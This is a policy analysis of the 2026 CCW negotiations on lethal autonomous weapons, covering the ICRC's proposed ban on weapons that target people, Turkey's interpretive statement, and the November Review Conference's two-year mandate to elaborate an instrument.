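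The omission that critics consider most serious predates the last week. The July draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC asked delegations to add a paragraph, 35 bis, that would have done so. It would have banned the development and use of weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and of any weapon whose target profile represents people.

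The words "presence, proximity or contact" come from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines. The ban would cover a drone that searches for the shape of a human body but not a munition that searches for tanks, even though the crew may die, because the munition's target profile represents the vehicle. The paragraph refers to a weapon's use as well as its design, so the ban would also cover an anti-vehicle weapon that somebody reprogrammed to hunt people.

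The ICRC mainly argues that a sensor may not recognise when a soldier has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Using a machine that keeps firing at human shapes might therefore violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids conducting attacks on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

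Its other arguments concern what happens once the weapons exist. Police might use them, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. IHL does not regulate ordinary policing, so better compliance with it would not solve that problem. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify the weapons.

States that consider existing law sufficient would answer that it already forbids attacks on civilians, the wounded and people who surrender. They would say this bars a commander from using an autonomous weapon if he or she cannot prevent such attacks, and that its use should otherwise be allowed. Their argument is strongest for a guarded minefield or a fenced military perimeter far from any town, where no civilian has a reason to be. A total ban would prohibit an autonomous weapon there even if an operator watched it constantly.

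However, even in that empty area an attacking soldier may drop a rifle and raise both hands. The operator would have to notice and stop the weapon before it fired, and might again have too little time. The ICRC's case is therefore strong where weapons work without close supervision, but more open to dispute for a supervised weapon in a closed area. Negotiators could consider a narrow exception for supervised weapons, but it would be hard to enforce unless they also agreed what supervision requires.

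With the ban and the ICRC's proposed limit to objects that are military by nature, the upper tier of the text would have prohibited more than what was already unlawful.

### Is existing law enough?

After the report was adopted, Russia, which opposes new restrictions, told the CCW parties that autonomous weapons had large advantages that could reduce harm. Le Poidevin lists Russia, India and Turkey among the states that want to rely on existing rules.

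The United States makes a narrower argument against fixed standards of human control. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), US representatives said that IHL does not require such standards and that they could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities. The argument is serious because IHL requires people to follow the rules on an attack, and there may be several technical ways to do so. A standard written around the systems of 2026 could also rule out a safer design ten years later.

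Austria fears the opposite problem, that each government will interpret the general rules in its own way. Two states could both accept that an attacker must limit a weapon's effects, while one requires realistic trials before every new type of operation and the other is satisfied with the manufacturer's figures. If the law already requires adequate evidence, governments should give up little by writing that down. The resistance to doing so suggests that they disagree about what existing law requires, not only about whether to add to it.

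Delegations could have narrowed this disagreement without creating fixed limits by separating the measures that existing law requires from those that are only good practice, as the United States had suggested, and keeping both. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) proposed deleting "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to the measures on review, testing and bias, so that these measures could become duties in a treaty. That would have gone too far for states that reject a treaty.

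### What the report does in law

The report does not create a treaty, and no state breaks international law merely by ignoring one of its recommendations. The mandate had left the form of any instrument open, and the group recommended the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". France reminded delegates on 3 September that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one. Portugal said the delegates were neither codifying nor developing international law, which it thought gave them more flexibility.

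A "must" in such a document describes a duty that comes from either a treaty, such as Additional Protocol I, or customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. A commander who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against civilians commits a war crime with or without the report. If an army skips a test that the report only recommends, it may not have broken any rule.

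The text could still have an indirect legal effect. Lawyers may cite a document that no CCW party blocked as evidence of what governments believe the law already requires. A defence ministry writing its first policy on these weapons may copy the measures into national rules, which would bind its forces. A cautious government therefore has reason to limit what others can infer from its agreement.

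### How Turkey joined the consensus and limited it

In its statement on the last evening, Turkey said it was ready to join consensus "on the clear understanding" that the elements created no new obligations and did not change existing ones, according to the United Nations transcript.

The delegate said that Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, understood the paragraphs containing "must", including those on prohibitions and legal review, to apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations. Turkey would therefore conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations, not because the protocol requires them of other states.

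Another government might still argue that Turkey, by accepting the report, had recognised the report's rules as customary law, which binds every state. Turkey said its acceptance should not be understood in this way and called the text "a technical reference". That statement makes it much harder to use the report as proof that Turkey accepts a customary rule, though it cannot release Turkey from one that already binds it.

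To protect its industry, Turkey also said the report did not affect legitimate research and development or require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Such material is among the things an outside inspector would most want to see, so Turkey's understanding would limit any attempt to turn the testing measures into a verification system.

Finally, it said the group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one. It asked for the statement to appear in the meeting's record and on the convention's website, and in den Bosch agreed.

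Turkey's understanding is different from a reservation, which a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude some provisions or change how they apply to it. Here there was no treaty, and the understanding does not bind anyone else. Brazil or Austria could still propose the same paragraphs as treaty articles, although Turkey could then refuse consensus.

For a chair, this kind of statement is often worth accepting. Without this option, Turkey might have insisted that the paragraphs it disliked be changed for everyone. But someone who reads only the report may overestimate how much the parties agree, so anyone relying on a paragraph should also read the statements that delegations made around its adoption.

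### Austria's reading of the same report

Austria joined the same consensus but drew the opposite conclusion. Despite its complaints about the text, it told the CCW parties that the shared understanding on core elements was "no minor feat". It considered the elements a solid basis for negotiating a protocol and said another mandate limited to deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes.

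Comparing the adopted report with the ICRC's August paper helps show how solid that basis is. In the paper, the ICRC called the July elements "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and listed four groups of provisions that states had to keep: the description of the weapons, the prohibitions, the measures on human control and the requirements on testing and reliability. The adopted report kept the description of the weapons, with different wording, but dropped something from each of the other three groups.

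Austria's conclusion is still sound, and Human Rights Watch shares it. Negotiators can add what a first draft lacks, and the report gives them a common description of the weapons, a rule on anticipated effects and an outline of national measures. But the report does not commit Turkey, Russia or any other party to negotiate a treaty, and its second recommendation left the group's future to another consensus decision.

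## From report to decision: the November 2026 Review Conference

The GGE cannot put its own report into effect, so on 4 September 2026 it sent the report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. It recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to take those decisions.

Delegations also disagreed on whether the conference should endorse the elements or only take note of them. Endorsement would mean approval, so later drafters could treat the elements as common ground, while taking note would only record that the document exists. According to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, India and Norway wanted the conference to endorse the elements. Panama, which regretted the gaps in them, wanted it to take note.

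There was much more disagreement about the group's future. Nobody at the September meeting proposed closing the GGE, but delegations were divided on whether it should now negotiate and, if so, what.

### The president and the committee chair

The preparatory committee met the week after the GGE adopted its report. Its job was to settle the conference's provisional agenda, programme of work and draft rules of procedure, and to nominate the people who would run the conference. Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador, chaired the committee and then presided over the conference. Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador in Geneva, chaired Main Committee II, which dealt with proposals for new protocols and with autonomous weapons.

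Schialer could hear delegations, consult them and their regional groups between meetings, and look for a mandate that everyone could accept. His committee could only pass its work to the plenary, the full meeting of the parties. Thöni ran the plenary, so he could arrange the timetable, move the talks into informal meetings and ask at the end whether anyone objected. Neither could put the mandate to a vote.

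Schialer started early by giving the floor to in den Bosch, who presented the GGE's report. Then 26 parties and four observers gave their views in a single morning. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had circulated a paper listing the options for the next phase, and Belgium had held a side event on it. The four governments did not all want the same result, which probably made their paper easier for others to use. The list also let delegations say which options they could not accept, and Brazil immediately ruled out a simple extension of the existing mandate.

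### The case for a binding protocol

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that they wanted a legally binding protocol to the CCW.

They mainly argued, as Austria had in September, that more deliberation would not settle the remaining disputes. Mexico thought the gaps in the report were useful in one respect, because they showed which subjects needed a rule. The ICRC's delegate repeatedly described the old mandate as finished and said the only sensible next step was to create the instrument that the elements were meant for.

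They also argued that time was short. The ICRC warned in June, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), that these weapons were already in use and spreading fast. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the conference in a video message for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

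Singapore accepted that many people regard a binding treaty as the "gold standard", but said a premature one would not meet that standard because it could hardly be effective without the states that build and use these weapons. Singapore was open to a mandate for more detailed legal and technical work. The weakness of this position is that it lets the states with the most advanced weapons decide when a treaty is no longer premature.

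### Negotiating first and choosing the legal form later

Norway wanted the conference to order negotiations on an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. It said a binding text should be one of the aims, but the same document could also contain guidelines and other practical measures. Switzerland preferred a binding instrument and was open to a similar mixture. In November, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a protocol. Stanciuc draws on reports by Politico and the US broadcaster NPR.

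Norway pointed to a good precedent inside the CCW, the early-2000s talks on explosive remnants of war, the shells and bombs left after the fighting ends. The parties supplemented those negotiations with meetings of technical experts. Their mandate also left the status of the instrument open, and in 2003 they adopted a binding protocol. But the major powers were less opposed to that protocol, which deals largely with clearing up after a war and leaves armed forces free to choose most of their weapons.

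### More time, or no new rules

In September, the United States asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions each year. It wanted subgroups for particular legal or technical issues, and voluntary exchanges in which governments would explain how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons. It said the GGE had not had time to settle the details of how existing rules apply, or when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. At the conference it then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc.

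Some of this was sensible whether or not one supports a treaty. A subgroup of engineers and military lawyers could make more progress on the question of modified weapons than a plenary of 128 delegations, and France had also listed that question as unfinished. But the five years would have run until about the next review conference, and the result would still have been voluntary. India similarly asked for enough time for structured deliberation and a forum where states could compare how they apply the agreed elements at home.

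Russia also wanted a new mandate, but one under which the GGE would "remain a forum for discussions". It saw no need for new restrictions and considered it counterproductive to discuss autonomous weapons anywhere else. Together, these positions would have confined the subject to the CCW while preventing it from making rules there.

Supporters of a treaty also had a threat. Panama said that if the parties only renewed the old mandate, it would propose a maximum of five meeting days. The threat was weak because a shorter session would have suited the opponents of new rules quite well.

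### Counting the supporters

Delegates and journalists used several figures for the support behind new rules, and the figures do not count the same thing.

| Date | Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 46 | Negotiations on the basis of the chair's text |
| End of the March 2026 GGE session | 72 | The same |
| 4 September 2026 | 76, of which 70 are CCW parties | The same |
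| 4 September 2026 | 130 | A legally binding instrument in general, at any time since monitoring began |
| Autumn 2026 | 163 | The First Committee's resolution on autonomous weapons |
| Middle of the November conference | 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |

The first four rows come from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The organisation has an interest in high numbers, but it explains that it counted states that had spoken individually or joined a group statement. In March, 26 new countries declared their support, many of them through a statement by the African parties. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, also recorded a rise from over 40 to over 70 that week. In September, Brazil read out a statement for 47 countries, four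 of which were new.

The 70 CCW parties make up about 55 per cent of the membership, enough to win a vote but not to reach consensus. They had declared their support for versions of the text under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026. The GGE cut several important provisions later that week, so the figure does not measure support for the report it adopted. But some of these governments, including Austria, Brazil and Norway, said afterwards that the weaker text was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

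The resolution received 163 votes in favour in the General Assembly's First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support grew slightly from the committee's vote a year earlier, on 6 November 2025, which Stop Killer Robots recorded as 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions. The 164 votes recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) are not the right comparison because they were cast in the full Assembly, which votes after the committee.

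A vote for such a resolution is a fairly easy commitment. The 2025 text called on the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", which a government could support without wanting a binding treaty. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states are outside it and could not take part in November's decision.

The campaign published its count halfway through the conference, under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. Being open to negotiating an instrument is weaker than supporting one, so probably no more than 98 states at the conference firmly supported it.

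### Observers, the agenda and the rules of procedure

A conference has to adopt its agenda and rules of procedure before it can do formal business. Both require consensus, so one party can hold up everything else without having to argue against a mandate on weapons.

According to Stanciuc, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and then blocked formal negotiations all week. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, which is not a party. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports more cautiously that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of "some" formal meetings.

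In September the preparatory committee, with Russia taking part, had endorsed the provisional agenda and programme of work for Schialer's committee. But a provisional agenda is not binding until the conference adopts it. Russia had also given some warning. It told the September meeting that Main Committee II should take up additional subjects only if they already had consensus, and that it would not accept the use of explosive weapons in towns or gender as subjects. At the start of the GGE's final session the week before, it had made its consent to the rules conditional on limits for observers.

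Delegations got around the obstruction by meeting informally, but observers can attend informal meetings only if the participants let them. The ICRC and the campaigners, who knew the text as well as most governments did, therefore had less chance to comment on the wording as it changed. The EU's exclusion harmed the debate less, because its member states could still speak for themselves.

Russia's motive is hard to prove. It has tried to restrict observers at CCW meetings since at least 2024, so it may care about the issue for its own sake. But the GGE's mandate was about to expire, and if the week ended without a decision, no group would be left to work on these weapons. That outcome was worse for governments that wanted a treaty than for those that saw no need for new rules, so every hour spent on the agenda put pressure on the supporters of a treaty. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria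 softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

### The mandate of 21 November

Diplomats told Farge that negotiators argued for hours on the last night over a few words. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, and Thöni announced the result to reporters.

The parties gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to the decision quoted by Løvold. The instrument must fall within the framework of humanitarian law, and the group must report back in 2028. According to Jurist, the group is to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the states will choose between them only when the drafting is finished. Because the group works by consensus, an opponent of a treaty can block that recommendation and then object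 again when the parties decide.

| Mandate | Who wanted it | What the group would produce | Time | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding protocol | The seven proposing states, the ICRC | A new protocol to the CCW | The ICRC asked for rules within a year | Binding |
| Negotiations with the form left open | Norway; France and Germany supported variants | An instrument, possibly with binding and non-binding parts | Not specified | Settled during the talks |
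| US proposal | United States | Optional guidelines | Five years | Non-binding |
| Russian position | Russia | Further discussion | Not specified | No new restrictions |
| Adopted mandate | All parties, by consensus | "An instrument" | Two years | Left until the drafting ends |

The governments that wanted rules got a timetable of two years instead of five. They also got a complete document to work on, whereas the 2023 mandate had asked only for elements of one. In exchange, they gave up the word "negotiate" and any mention of a legally binding result.

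"Elaborate" was a clever choice because governments can read it in two ways. In UN practice it can mean drafting a treaty. The General Assembly set up a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a binding one. In ordinary English the word can also mean adding detail to something that already exists, and a government that dislikes treaties can read it that way. The first sessions in 2027 will probably show which reading the chair adopts, for example by whether the next draft has numbered articles and a clause on how states join.

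### Two readings of the same night

Thöni called the agreement a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks and said diplomacy could still deliver results in a divided world. According to The Brussels Times, he said the parties had agreed to start drafting an international instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented the result similarly.

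Others saw the outcome as a failure. Deen called it a dead end, and the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". According to the Associated Press, Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said that the parties were putting the problem off for two more years. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risks, complained that states had settled for talking while the weapons enabled atrocities.

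Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, spoke of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass that was half full or half empty, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. An unnamed diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Farge the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

"Dead end" goes too far, because delegations can now propose a full text, including the provisions that the GGE dropped in September, and no one can object that the mandate covers only elements. Thöni describes the task fairly but is too optimistic about the prospects, since no opponent of binding rules changed its position in November. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had all resisted such rules, so a different Russian policy would not by itself produce a treaty.

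The new mandate may also leave the group short of time. The GGE had 30 meeting days over three years to agree a set of elements. If the parties keep to ten days a year, the group will have 20 days to turn those elements into a complete instrument and settle the disputes it could not resolve in September. The extra sessions the United States has requested would help even delegations that disagree with it about the result.

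The group also needs a new chair. News reports of the November decision name no successor to in den Bosch and give no dates for the 2027 sessions. The parties have to agree on both, and after the dispute over the agenda, neither agreement is certain. An early appointment would matter a great deal because in den Bosch relied heavily on consultations between sessions, and nobody can begin those on the group's behalf until the parties choose a chair.

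### If the CCW fails again

Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be ready to leave the present framework. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had advised governments in August that they would still have a procedural option if the conference could not reach consensus on a protocol mandate.

One such option is Article 8 of the CCW itself, which Panama suggested exploring in September and which the options paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore also mentions. Under this article any party can propose an additional protocol. If a majority of the parties agree, the UN secretary-general convenes a conference and invites all states. A majority is 65 of the 128 parties, so the 70 that were ready to negotiate in September could have called a conference if they had all agreed to this route. But the conference has to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention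 itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Even if a majority started the talks, Russia or the United States could therefore argue that adopting a protocol requires consensus.

The General Assembly can vote to open negotiations and can let a conference adopt a treaty by vote. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted the same text a few days later by 154 votes to 3. This year's resolution received 163 votes in favour, so supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons might expect the same outcome.

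A government that supports negotiations in Geneva may still vote against holding them in New York, and the tallies of support do not show how many would. In September, South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate but warned in the same statement against moving the talks out of the CCW. India and South Korea also warned against splitting the work between forums.

The remaining possibility is a treaty among willing states, outside the UN if necessary. In 1996 a CCW review conference tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to write one, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. In 2006 states at another review conference did not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions. Norway then started separate talks, and more than 100 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Each process took little more than a year because the governments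 that might have blocked the result had no veto.

These treaties have lasted, and their members still meet to carry them out. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) lists a meeting on cluster munitions in Laos among the main events of autumn 2026. But the treaties have become less secure. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. States that border a well-armed rival may be just as reluctant to give up autonomous weapons unless the rival does too.

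The weapons differ too. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse and watch a government destroy them, but a weapon's autonomy may depend on its software. A drone that needs an operator's approval today might attack without it after an update and look the same in storage. The precedent is therefore more useful for a ban on a recognisable type of weapon, such as one built to hunt people, than for detailed rules on how long a commander may leave a weapon active.

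A separate treaty could restore what the GGE dropped to reach consensus, including that ban and the requirements on reliability and traceability, but it is harder to predict which states would join. France and Germany endorsed negotiations on the chair's text in 2025, but by November 2026 neither was insisting on a fully binding protocol, and they might not follow Austria or Brazil into negotiations outside the CCW. If no large military power joined, the treaty would mainly bind states that do not make these weapons, although it could still affect what their suppliers can sell them.

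The two-year mandate gives the supporters a reason to stay in Geneva for now. Their position there would be stronger if they had a host government and a draft ready for one of the other routes before the group reports in 2028. In November they had neither ready, and they gave way in the last hours because otherwise there would have been no mandate.
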